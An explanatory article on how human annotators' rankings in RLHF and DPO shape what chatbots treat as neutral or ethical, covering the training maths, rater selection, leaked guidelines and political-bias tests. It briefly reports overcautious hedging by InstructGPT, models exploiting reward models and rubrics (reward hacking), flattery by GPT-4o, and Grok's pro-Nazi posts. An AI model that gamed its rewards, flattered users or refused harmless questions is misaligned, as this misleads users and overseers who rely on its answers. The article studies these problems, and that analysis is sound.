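# How human annotators' rankings shape what chatbots treat as neutral and ethical, and why the work goes undisclosed

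## How do annotators' rankings become a chatbot's answers?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare different answers to the same prompt, and the developer then trains the chatbot to give more answers of the kind they preferred. These people, called annotators or raters, are mostly paid workers who follow written guidelines from the company that commissions the work. RLHF is one part of a longer training process, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Raters can look up the boiling point of water, but they can't look up which of two answers about abortion or policing is better, so their rankings on such topics help settle what the chatbot treats as neutral, harmful or decent. Developers publish little about who the raters are, what their guidelines contain or how the company combines their votes.

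Every chatbot begins as a base model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next words. It holds a great deal of information but has not been trained to answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) gives two models the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some remarks about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, a model trained with RLHF and related methods, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

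The method is older than chatbots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to teach software agents things that a person can recognise but cannot easily put into a formula, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. They could also call the two equally good, or say that the clips could not be compared, in which case the researchers left the pair out of the data. In the main experiments, contractors worked from a task description of one or two sentences and took three to five seconds over each pair. The researchers fitted a function that predicted these choices and trained the agent to score well on it. The backflip took about an hour of human time.

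OpenAI's InstructGPT established the standard recipe for language models in 2022. Success is harder to define for an answer about politics than for a backflip, where it is fairly clear. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) argues that the method's main risk comes from developers taking mathematics built for control problems with a definite goal and applying it to language, where the notion of value is often vague.

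### One contested prompt

Suppose a developer's training prompts include the question "Should a city cut its police budget?" Developers usually first train the base model on example answers so that it replies to questions at all. The model then generates several candidate answers. Answer A sets out the arguments for and against a cut without taking a side. Answer B makes the case for a cut and mentions the objections at the end. Answer C is a refusal to discuss politics. Raters read the guidelines and rank the answers. A rater who ranks A first, B second and C third supplies three comparisons: A over B, A over C and B over C.

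Many interfaces let raters show how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, from early work at Anthropic, with no tie option. Developers then discard most of this detail because, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 8*, the usual training method needs only a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer. The resulting record is the same whether a rater found A slightly clearer than B or found B outrageous.

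### From votes to a score

The developer next fits a reward model, which gives any answer a number that predicts how raters would like it. It is usually a copy of the language model with an added layer that outputs a single score. To connect scores with choices, developers have traditionally used a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If rA and rB are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

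P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches one as A's lead grows. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points predicts who will win. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the difference between them. The model therefore predicts that raters will prefer an answer that scores 3 to one that scores 2 for the same prompt, but a score of 3 doesn't mean that the answer is good.

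If two in three raters prefer A to B, the fitted probability should be 2/3. This requires 1 + exp(−(rA − rB)) = 3/2, so exp(−(rA − rB)) = 1/2 and the gap between the scores is ln 2, about 0.69. Training reaches this value by minimizing a penalty, which for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. When votes split two to one, the total penalty is smallest at a predicted probability of exactly 2/3. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a preference for A among nine in ten raters gives a gap of ln 9, about 2.2. If every rater picks A, no finite gap fits best, and the gap widens until something else in the training stops it. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one option is far better.

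A working reward model must also score answers that no rater has seen, so it has to learn which features of the text predict raters' choices across all the comparisons, rather than just store 0.69 for this pair. If raters tended to prefer two-sided answers on policing, the model may well favour two-sided answers on rent control too. It may equally have learned to favour shorter paragraphs, because A had them. According to Lambert, the single score reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the annotator's culture and the interface used for the comparison.

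A reward model's scores depend on the model it was built from as well as on its raters' rankings. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love". A Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, gave them to variants of "Freedom". The difference persisted when the researchers trained new reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. These tests scored only single words, and the researchers class the effect as medium-sized, so the results do not show how much a full answer about police budgets would shift.

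### From the score to the chatbot

In the last step the model generates answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Pushed without limit, this would favour any text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore maximise the average reward minus a penalty, β times a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they started (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the exact solution to this problem:

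trained probability of an answer ∝ base probability × exp(r/β)

"Base" means the model just before preference training. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", because the values must still be rescaled so that the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. The rescaling cancels when two answers are compared, so the odds of A against B are the base odds multiplied by exp((rA − rB)/β).

Suppose the base model produces B three times as often as A, and the reward gap in favour of A is ln 2. With β = 1 the odds of A double, and B still leads by three to two. With β = 0.5 they rise fourfold and A leads by four to three. With β = 0.1 they rise by a factor of 1,024, so A comes out about 341 times as often as B, and a two-to-one majority among raters has become something close to a fixed answer. The votes and the reward model are the same in all three cases. A large β holds the chatbot near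 its starting point, and a small one lets it chase the reward. The absolute size of β tells an outsider little, though, because doubling β and every reward leaves the result unchanged. (Christian and colleagues write the constant the other way up, as exp(β·r), so in their notation a large β means a loose tie to the base model.)

When raters are evenly split between two answers to a contested question, the reward gap in the formula is zero, and the chatbot keeps whatever leaning the base model had between them. An answer that the base model never produces stays at zero probability, however much raters would have liked it. Real training only approximates this ideal solution, but both points hold roughly in practice, since preference training reweights what the base model can already produce.

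Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model close to text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the answers from collapsing into a single high-scoring one. The chipmaker NVIDIA, which publishes the Nemotron language models, reports in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) that the problem behind the first reason is growing. Larger and more capable models increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, particularly when the reward model is smaller or weaker than they are.

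### The same rankings without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. If the reward determines the trained probabilities, one can also work backwards and write the reward in terms of the probabilities: it equals β × log(trained probability / base probability), plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the common term cancels. The developer can then train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, by minimising

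−log σ(β × [log(trained/base) for the chosen answer − log(trained/base) for the rejected answer])

where σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)). Each step makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger where the model has the pair the wrong way round. With two raters in three for A, the ideal result is the same as before: the log-odds of A against B move by ln 2 divided by β. The attraction, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), is a simpler and more stable procedure. Llama 3 and Tülu 3 both used DPO in 2024. The method does nothing to change whose preferences count, since it starts from the same rankings.

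### Where the value judgements come in

None of these formulas contains a view about the police. Leike and others claimed in 2018 that learning a reward from feedback is "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" as long as there is enough feedback. Lambert and colleagues quote this claim and reply that the organisation building the application must then say whose preferences it included and how it weighed them. The two positions are compatible, because the formulas can fit any set of preferences and the result depends on what the developer feeds into them.

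The process starts with prompts, which determine the topics the training covers. Their wording can also favor one side of an issue. "Should our city cut its police budget?" and "How can we stop the city gutting our police?" would draw different candidate answers and different rankings. If no prompts are about policing, the reward model has to extrapolate from the topics they do cover.

Raters are also limited to the candidate answers they are shown. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often better than the alternatives without being correct in any general sense. If all the candidates favour cutting the budget, raters can reward the mildest one but not an even-handed answer. Developers also prefer to collect rankings on answers from the model in training or closely related models, because such data works better. Raters therefore tend to choose among the kinds of answers the model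 already gives.

Rankings also depend on who the annotators are and what instructions they get. According to Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a developer has to decide how many annotators to hire, what qualifications to require, whether they should represent the wider population, and whether to remove those who give too many unexpected responses. In its guidelines, the developer can ask annotators which answer best fits company policy or which one they prefer, and the same person can easily rank answers differently depending on the question. A developer that tests annotators against gold labels (answers it has fixed in advance) will tend to keep those who agree with it.

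The developer's last choice is how to aggregate the rankings. If the developer keeps the two-to-one split over A and B, the fitted gap is ln 2. If the developer first takes a majority vote and records only "A preferred", the third rater's judgement is lost, and the reward model is trained on the same data as if all three had agreed. Each rule reflects a view about how much a minority's judgement should count. Coyne finds that technical reports often justify such choices only in part, or not at all.

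### Answers that nobody can check

Mathematics and programming leave much less room for annotators' judgment. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a set of 2,847 training problems from past programming competitions, each with its own tests. The system compiles and runs the model's program, then gives a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 for anything else. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it doesn't require raters to rank the programs.

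No such test exists for an answer about the police budget. Some facts in the answer can be checked, such as the size of the budget or last year's crime figures. There is no similar way to check whether the answer gives fair weight to public safety against other uses of the money, or whether a refusal to discuss the matter is prudent or evasive. Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer. The rankings thus have the most influence on the questions where people are most likely to disagree about how to rank the answers.

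Rubrics give developers a halfway option. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria that a grader, usually another model, applies to an open-ended answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats rubrics as a way to extend automatic rewards to fields such as medicine, but finds that they remain stand-ins for quality and that the model in training can learn to exploit them. Political questions add a further difficulty. A rubric could award a point for each side whose best argument appears in the answer, and a grader could check that reliably, but someone would first have to decide how many sides there are.

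### How current training mixes the signals

Human rankings are now a smaller part of a larger training process than they were for InstructGPT, which was trained in a single sequence: example answers, a reward model, then reinforcement learning. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how the recipe has changed since. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model mainly with verifiable rewards and used preference-based reward models at the end for general polish. In 2026 several developers began training separate specialist models for coding, mathematics or conversation, then merging their skills into one model.

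The reward model described in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) learned from HelpSteer3, a set of human preference annotations, from votes that visitors cast on the public comparison site Arena, and from synthetic safety data. Unlike a Bradley–Terry model, it is a language model that reasons about two answers before it scores them. NVIDIA trained it by rewarding it for matching the recorded rankings and helpfulness scores. *Nemotron 3 Nano* cites evidence that such models generalise better and are harder to exploit. The version in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* can also judge answers by written principles that the developer supplies, so the company can steer the chatbot without retraining the reward model. This is a form of AI feedback, in which a model's judgements replace a person's.

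A reward model can shape a chatbot before reinforcement learning begins. For the example conversations in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA's engineers had another company's model generate several replies to each prompt and used a reward model to pick the best one. For the safety examples, they generated responses to fit a policy they assigned to each prompt. On a sensitive subject, the company's rules may therefore influence the model before any comparison of answers does.

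The most recent of these systems, Nemotron 3.5 Super, combines the signals in one stage. Each training sample goes either to an automatic checker or to a reward model, depending on the task. NVIDIA's engineers also trained a specialist "alignment teacher", mainly by RLHF and partly on newly collected preference data. Its answers were compared with a fixed reply from Google's Gemma 4. In the final merging, this teacher received 20% of the prompts in the first round and 30% in the second, but these shares do not measure its influence. A question about police budgets has no automatic checker and would presumably go to the reward model, so preference data could influence the answers to such questions much more than the overall shares suggest.

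Nemotron is unusually well documented. Lambert reports that the exact balance between human and AI preference data is unknown for the latest models.

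## Do annotators give their own judgement or apply the company's?

A preference ranking records which answer a rater chose, but not whose standard the rater applied. Suppose a user asks how to lose ten kilos in a month, the chatbot suggests a diet of 600 calories a day, and a rater has to decide whether the reply is harmful. The label would look the same whether the rater gave a personal opinion, worked out what the company would want, or guessed how most people would react.

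Coyne distinguishes three roles that a company can give its raters. Under *extension*, raters stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every reply. If the designers disagree with a rater about the diet, they have no reason to defer to the rater. Under *evidence*, raters tell the designers something they could not have found out alone, such as whether 600 calories a day is dangerous or whether most people would object to a chatbot that recommends it. Under *authority*, raters settle the matter as representatives of the public, which gives the company a reason to comply even if it thinks they got the diet wrong.

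A lone contractor has no such authority. Coyne thinks a group of raters could have it if they were a random or representative sample of the population and the company agreed to be bound by their decisions, which would make them a "mini-legislature". One objection is that raters can never be independent of a company that writes the questions and pays their wages. Coyne replies that governments also set up arm's-length agencies and accept their decisions. The comparison seems right but incomplete, because a government agency usually has a statute to protect it, which a pool of contractors lacks.

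Each role needs a different way of collecting judgements. The table shows Coyne's recommendations applied to the diet. It splits evidence in two because facts and opinions need to be handled differently.

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the work | How to combine votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | "Does this reply fit company policy?" | Compare raters with the designers' own labels and with each other | A single verdict, with disagreement treated as noise |
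| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge, such as dietitians | "Given what you know, is this diet dangerous?" | Compare raters with each other | Usually a single verdict |
| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or people with a good sense of public opinion | "Would most people find this reply harmful?" | Avoid agreement scores and designers' labels | The share of raters on each side |
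| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Should the chatbot be able to give this reply?" | Avoid agreement scores and designers' labels | Whatever rule is fair, with majority vote as a starting point |

The last two columns differ because disagreement means something different in each role. If raters are estimating a fact, a majority is more reliable than one person, provided each rater is right more than half the time and they make their mistakes independently. With three dietitians who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 78% of the time. This is the reasoning behind Condorcet's jury theorem, and it gives the company a good reason to discard the minority vote. It doesn't apply to public opinion, where the split is what the company wants to measure. If 60% of people find the diet harmful, a rater who finds it harmless hasn't made a mistake, and low agreement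 isn't a sign of careless work.

### Mixed roles

Companies rarely state which role they want annotators to play, and many combine features of several. If the designers want their own view of harm to follow the public's, a rater who tracks public opinion also acts as an extension of the designers. Raters can also serve as both evidence and authority. Coyne borrows a comparison with juries, whose verdicts people have reason to accept both because juries tend to find the truth and because the court chose the jurors at random. But raters cannot be both an authority and an extension of the designers, because their authority would rest on their independence, which a company removes when it selects raters for agreeing with it and overrules them when they don't.

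Coyne calls one common failure *self-defeat*. A company defeats its own aim if it wants to learn whether the public would object to the diet but drops the raters who disagree with its staff. Vague instructions lead to *fragmentation*. If the guidelines only ask whether the reply is harmful, one rater may apply what they take to be company policy while another thinks of a friend with an eating disorder. The reward model then learns from answers to different questions. Coyne suggests this may partly explain why agreement between raters is often low.

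In *misattribution*, a developer may present its raters to the public as independent experts or as the voice of the community while keeping control of their answers. The raters then appear partly responsible for a harmful reply, although the company in effect made the decision. Responsibility would stay with the company if it openly declared that the raters had an extension role.

### How OpenAI chose its raters for InstructGPT

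OpenAI described its raters in some detail in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). *Decoding Alignment* (2025) found no such information for GPT-4 or the work that followed.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It kept the team small so that its researchers could stay in close contact with people who did the work full-time. In a screening test, candidates flagged text likely to provoke strong negative feelings, including political material, and ranked several answers to the same prompt. The researchers measured how closely these flags and rankings agreed with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, and the researchers graded these replies from 1 to 7. The cutoffs were about 75% agreement and a grade of 6, though OpenAI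 treated these as soft limits and made the final choice subjectively.

OpenAI also asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. It could not legally hire by demographic group, and hoped the question would help it cover a broader range. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension and counts this question as a minor case of self-defeat, since OpenAI was seeking knowledge that its researchers lacked. For example, a candidate who flagged a phrase that is offensive in Bangladesh would have lost marks if the researchers had not recognised it as offensive. OpenAI's earlier paper on summarising text, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), has a similar tension. It argues that raters should include members of the groups a model will affect, but defines a good summary, in words Coyne quotes, as one that is good "according to our judgments".

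Nineteen of the InstructGPT raters answered a voluntary survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The figures give only a rough picture, since 22% of this group is four people. (*Decoding Alignment* reports that 53% were based in Southeast Asia, but in the original that is the share who identified as Southeast Asian.) The published results cover gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not political or religious views, so nobody can compare the raters' outlook with the model's.

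OpenAI's screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, and the researchers on the earlier summary project had agreed 73% of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers without the screening test. These raters agreed with each other 77.3% of the time and preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did. A reward model predicted the choices of raters whose rankings it had been trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other raters with 69.6% accuracy.

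This suggests that for most prompts it made little difference which of these contractors did the ranking, but most prompts were not contested. Of the prompts OpenAI used to train the reward model, 7.7% were requests for opinionated content and 1.1% for a moral judgement. A reward model could do well on the whole set and still reflect a narrow group's views on abortion. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts on which people disagree need more work. They could learn little about such disagreement from their own data because only one rater judged most comparisons.

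### Whose preferences did the model learn?

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their model reflected the raters' preferences, but also OpenAI's: "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They had written the raters' instructions and answered their questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers also had an influence, since they supplied most of the prompts for the rankings. For most of the project, these customers came off a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees. The researchers did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

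OpenAI could also change the rankings by giving the same raters different instructions. During training, it told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, and for the final evaluations it reversed that order. A conscientious rater could therefore have ranked the 600-calorie diet above a cautious reply during training and below it during evaluation. The evaluation guidelines allowed raters to prefer a much more helpful answer that was only slightly less harmless, except in high-stakes areas such as medical advice.

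The researchers had particular trouble measuring harm. Earlier in the project they asked raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but they dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the answer denigrated a protected group, contained violence or would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant. The last question is closer to a customer-service standard than a moral one.

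At least one instruction to raters seems to have affected the model's answers. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspected, but did not test, that this excessive hedging came partly from their instruction that raters reward "epistemic humility". If they were right, a habit that looks like the raters' own caution came partly from the guidelines. That habit would matter a good deal on political questions.

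### Gold labels and the removal of outliers

OpenAI's screening test is one version of a common practice. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), developers check how well raters agree with each other and with experts, and keep only those who agree closely with the experts. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes researchers labelling a small amount of data themselves, using their labels as the standard for measuring raters, and selecting the best performers as "super raters".

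Testing candidates against the company's own answers can change the data. Suppose that 100 candidates compare the diet with a reply that urges the user to see a doctor first. Sixty prefer the cautious reply and forty prefer the diet. The company tests all of them on 20 other pairs for which it has fixed the right answer. Everyone gets the twelve easy pairs right. The other eight are borderline, and the company has marked the cautious reply as better in each. A cautious candidate who misses one of the eight scores 95%, while a permissive candidate who misses six scores 70%, below the 75% cutoff, and has to leave.

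If all forty permissive candidates leave in this way, the remaining sixty all prefer the cautious reply about the diet, though nobody has changed their mind. Before the test, the gap between the two replies' scores that best fitted the votes was ln(60/40), or about 0.4. Afterwards, a larger gap always fits the votes better, and the reward model learns to score the cautious reply as if nobody disputed that it was better.

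Raters who stay may also adapt. A rater who depends on the pay and has lost points for permissive answers has good reason to mark the next one as the company would. If agreement then rises, it may be because raters have become better at predicting the gold label.

Companies need some check like this to avoid training on the work of people who click at random or keep getting factual questions wrong. But when the same test includes contested cases, a single score can't distinguish carelessness from disagreement. Screening may have had only a mild effect on InstructGPT, since the unscreened raters' preferences were similar to those of the screened raters, at least on ordinary prompts.

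Anthropic took the opposite approach in its 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant. According to Coyne, the researchers let crowdworkers interpret both terms "as they see fit", chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and did not filter them on agreement. They banned only a small number whose work was very poor. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work about as well as a smaller set of carefully checked labels. But they also kept a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, and Coyne points out that this diluted the raters' judgement with the researchers' own.

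DeepMind's researchers, also in 2022, asked raters whether an answer broke particular rules, such as a ban on financial advice. Coyne treats the raters' reports as evidence about a fact. That is a fair description of the rater's task, but someone first had to decide that a chatbot shouldn't give financial advice. A rater who correctly reports a breach is therefore also enforcing that policy.

### What leaked guidelines show

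More recent instructions have reached the public through leaks. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), an article for the news site 404 Media, describes internal OpenAI documents about hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. The reviewer reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to be asking for, and then rates and critiques a set of generated replies. In some cases the reviewer also sees an overview of the user's past use of the chatbot, which InstructGPT's raters did not have. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also uses human review for users who have opted in.

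The summary stage gives reviewers more influence than it may seem to, because they decide what the user wants before rating anything. One reviewer might write that the person who wants to lose ten kilos is looking for an effective diet, while another might write that this person is anxious about their body and wants reassurance. A reply that serves the first purpose well could serve the second badly.

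Under OpenAI's guide, the style should be "clear, natural and appropriately warm", but reviewers decide how warm is appropriate. The documents also show contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop describing itself in human terms. OpenAI had its own reasons to reduce flattery, since it faces lawsuits alleging that an overly flattering model, GPT-4o, contributed to several suicides. If reviewers enjoy flattery as much as other people do, following the guideline means favouring responses they like less. Reviewers don't decide some tasks themselves, because they must escalate those "with potential safety concerns", which could well include one where a user plans to live on 600 calories a day.

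xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly gave its raters political instructions. *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, Snoswell's commentary on the pro-Nazi remarks that xAI's chatbot Grok posted in July 2025, summarises a Business Insider investigation into them. xAI told the raters, whom it calls "AI tutors", to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". In the onboarding documents, the company wrote that Grok should not "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias". It also wanted Grok to avoid claiming that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, which also draws on Business Insider, reports that xAI instructed reviewers to challenge Grok's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics.

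At least in these second-hand accounts, the named targets are all on one side of politics. A left-wing tutor who followed such instructions faithfully would push Grok in the same direction as a right-wing one. Under the rule about two-sided debates, however, a tutor comparing answers about police budgets must first decide for themselves whether both sides have merit.

None of this shows how much the tutors changed Grok. Snoswell thinks the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation, was probably a key factor in the July posts. In it, xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

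### Do raters encode their own values?

In the projects above, raters' judgements reflected the company's values as well as their own. OpenAI picked people who agreed with its researchers, told them which qualities to put first and advised them on hard cases. If a rater marks the diet as harmful because the guidelines forbid extreme diets, the data reflects the company's value, which the rater may not share. Critics of RLHF sometimes overlook this influence and say that raters encode their own values in the chatbot.

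If raters mostly apply a rulebook, their rankings should change when the instructions change, and raters given the same instructions should rank similarly. In the InstructGPT project, screened and unscreened raters had similar preferences, which offers a little support for the second prediction. But people may also agree that one email is clearer than another without any rulebook. OpenAI changed its instructions between training and evaluation but did not publish a comparison of the rankings produced under each version. Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how instructions affect the data.

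There is also a good argument that annotators give their own judgement, because the rulebooks are vague where it matters. OpenAI's evaluation guidelines listed "bad real-world advice" as a form of harm, but annotators still had to decide whether 600 calories a day was bad advice. After giving definitions and exceptions, OpenAI warned annotators that the trade-offs could be difficult and told them to "use your best judgment".

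Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to measure how much discretion this leaves. They compare raters to judges, who also have to apply broad principles to cases that nobody foresaw. In the diet example, "be helpful" may favour the plan and "avoid harm" may favour the warning, so someone has to decide which counts for more. Unlike judges, who work within a system of precedents and review, raters just pick an answer, and their reasons aren't recorded in the dataset.

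The researchers used two public sets of human comparisons, one from Anthropic's 2022 work and one from Peking University. They took 21 principles from an earlier project on rules for chatbots and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge which of two answers each principle favoured, if either. In 15–20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different answers. In the rest, either every principle that had a preference favoured the same answer, or none had a preference.

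Even when the principles agreed on the better answer, raters often chose the other one. They did so in 28.9% of such pairs in Anthropic's data. In the Peking data, the rate was about 14% when they judged overall preference or safety and 20% when they judged helpfulness. Choosing at random would give 50%. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is too strong. The researchers selected the 21 principles, which were not the raters' instructions, and Anthropic had told its raters to use their own sense of what was harmful. A pair also counts as a consensus if one principle favours an answer and the other twenty are neutral. GPT-4o may have misjudged some pairs too, and the researchers acknowledge that applying even one principle, such as "reject cruelty", can take discretion. The figures therefore don't measure how often raters broke rules, but they do show that a long list of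 sensible principles fails to predict many of the raters' choices.

When principles conflicted, the raters in Anthropic's data sided most often with the principles against conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty, and least often with being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. No principle won every time. Part of this ordering comes from the assignment. Anthropic collected this portion of the data to make its model less harmful, and raters looking for harm will naturally give less weight to helpfulness.

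Raters' own values probably matter most where a company gives little instruction and does little filtering, as Anthropic did in 2022, and less where it screens for agreement and spells out the answer. Most projects will fall between these, and the balance can differ between prompts in the same project.

It is also unclear how much of the raters' weighting reaches the finished chatbot. Buyl and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's data and compared their rankings of the principles with the human raters' ranking. A reward model built on Llama ordered 14% of pairs of principles differently from the raters, and one built on Mistral differed on 21%. The chatbots trained with these reward models differed from the raters on 71% and 44% of pairs, about the same as before the training. The researchers tested each chatbot by asking it to choose between two answers, and its choices may not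 match how it writes its own answers.

Raters would still have discretion under stricter guidelines. Buyl and colleagues note that more specific principles conflict less often but leave more cases uncovered, and that adding principles to fill the gaps is likely to create new conflicts. A ban on diets below 800 calories would settle the case of the 600-calorie plan, but a rater would still have to judge a 900-calorie plan for someone who mentions a past eating disorder.

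AI feedback moves the discretion from annotators to a model. Coyne observes that the written principles are usually specific enough to carry some of the designers' preferences, while the model's interpretation of them comes from its training text. When Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 judge Anthropic's pairs, the models' rankings of the principles differed from the human ranking on 35% to 53% of pairs. All three models tended to rank support for democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views near the top.

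## What makes an answer politically neutral, and who says so?

A company can tell its raters to prefer the more neutral of two answers about police budgets, but the raters still have to decide what "neutral" means. Academics and developers have recently proposed at least five definitions precise enough to test. They use these definitions to evaluate finished chatbots, but a developer could also write any of them into its guidelines for raters. An answer that is neutral under one definition is often not neutral under another. Members of the public judge the answers under three of the definitions, and a language model judges them under the other two.

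### Slant as readers see it

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall treat an answer as neutral if readers see no slant in it. They put 30 contested questions to 24 language models, hid the models' names, and had Americans compare pairs of answers and judge which party, if either, each answer favoured. They collected 180,126 judgements from 10,007 people, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning.

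One question was whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. Readers placed Alibaba's Qwen's answer well to the left, Amazon's Nova's fairly far to the right, and Google's Gemini's in the middle. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* (2025), an essay on the project, argues for relying on readers because such questions have no correct answer to measure against, so researchers can only compare how slanted different answers seem. Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did, but even Democrats saw it in three of the five major models.

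These perceptions can change quickly. In May 2025 readers found OpenAI's models the most slanted, but by late summer it was Grok, which Elon Musk had promised to make politically neutral. A short instruction to be neutral also reduced the slant that readers, particularly Republicans, saw, so a company can change how slanted its model seems without collecting new rankings.

### Tests that a model grades

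Anthropic defines neutrality as equal treatment. Its test, described in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), gives a model 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair take opposite sides of the same topic, such as one for an essay in favour of cutting police budgets and one for an essay against. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, then grades whether the two responses match in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

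Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on Anthropic's main measure of even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Under this measure, a completely one-sided essay is fine if the model's essay for the opposite side is just as good. Grok was the most left-leaning model in Hall's results from about the same time, but Hall's test measures something different. A model can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still lean left when someone simply asks whether the death penalty should be abolished. Anthropic separately counts how often a response acknowledges the other side, which Opus 4.1 did in 46% of cases and Llama 4 in 31%.

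OpenAI instead lists the faults that make an answer biased. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) names five:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting their words in scare quotes
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when the user didn't ask for that
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

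OpenAI's researchers wrote about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political angles each, and had the GPT-5 thinking model score the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Emotionally charged questions produced the most bias, and liberal ones produced more than conservative ones. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users show signs of political bias. That figure is a poor measure of how ChatGPT handles political questions, because most conversations aren't about politics.

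In both tests, the company wrote the standard the model applies. OpenAI's researchers checked their grader against reference answers they had written to illustrate the Model Spec, the company's statement of how its models should behave. Even these answers did not score a perfect zero. Outsiders have some say. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum. Since early 2024, Anthropic has also trained its models towards written character traits, one of which is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Here too, the company decided what neutral behaviour looks like, rather than a panel of raters.

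Hall objects that companies shouldn't grade themselves. A model that picked up a slant in training may be unable to detect it in its own answers, and the public is unlikely to trust the result. Anthropic did check its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against other models. It agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of even-handedness judgements and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. This shows that models are consistent, which is useful, but two models can agree because they both miss the same slant. Hall reports that models' judgements of slant often differ from those of Americans.

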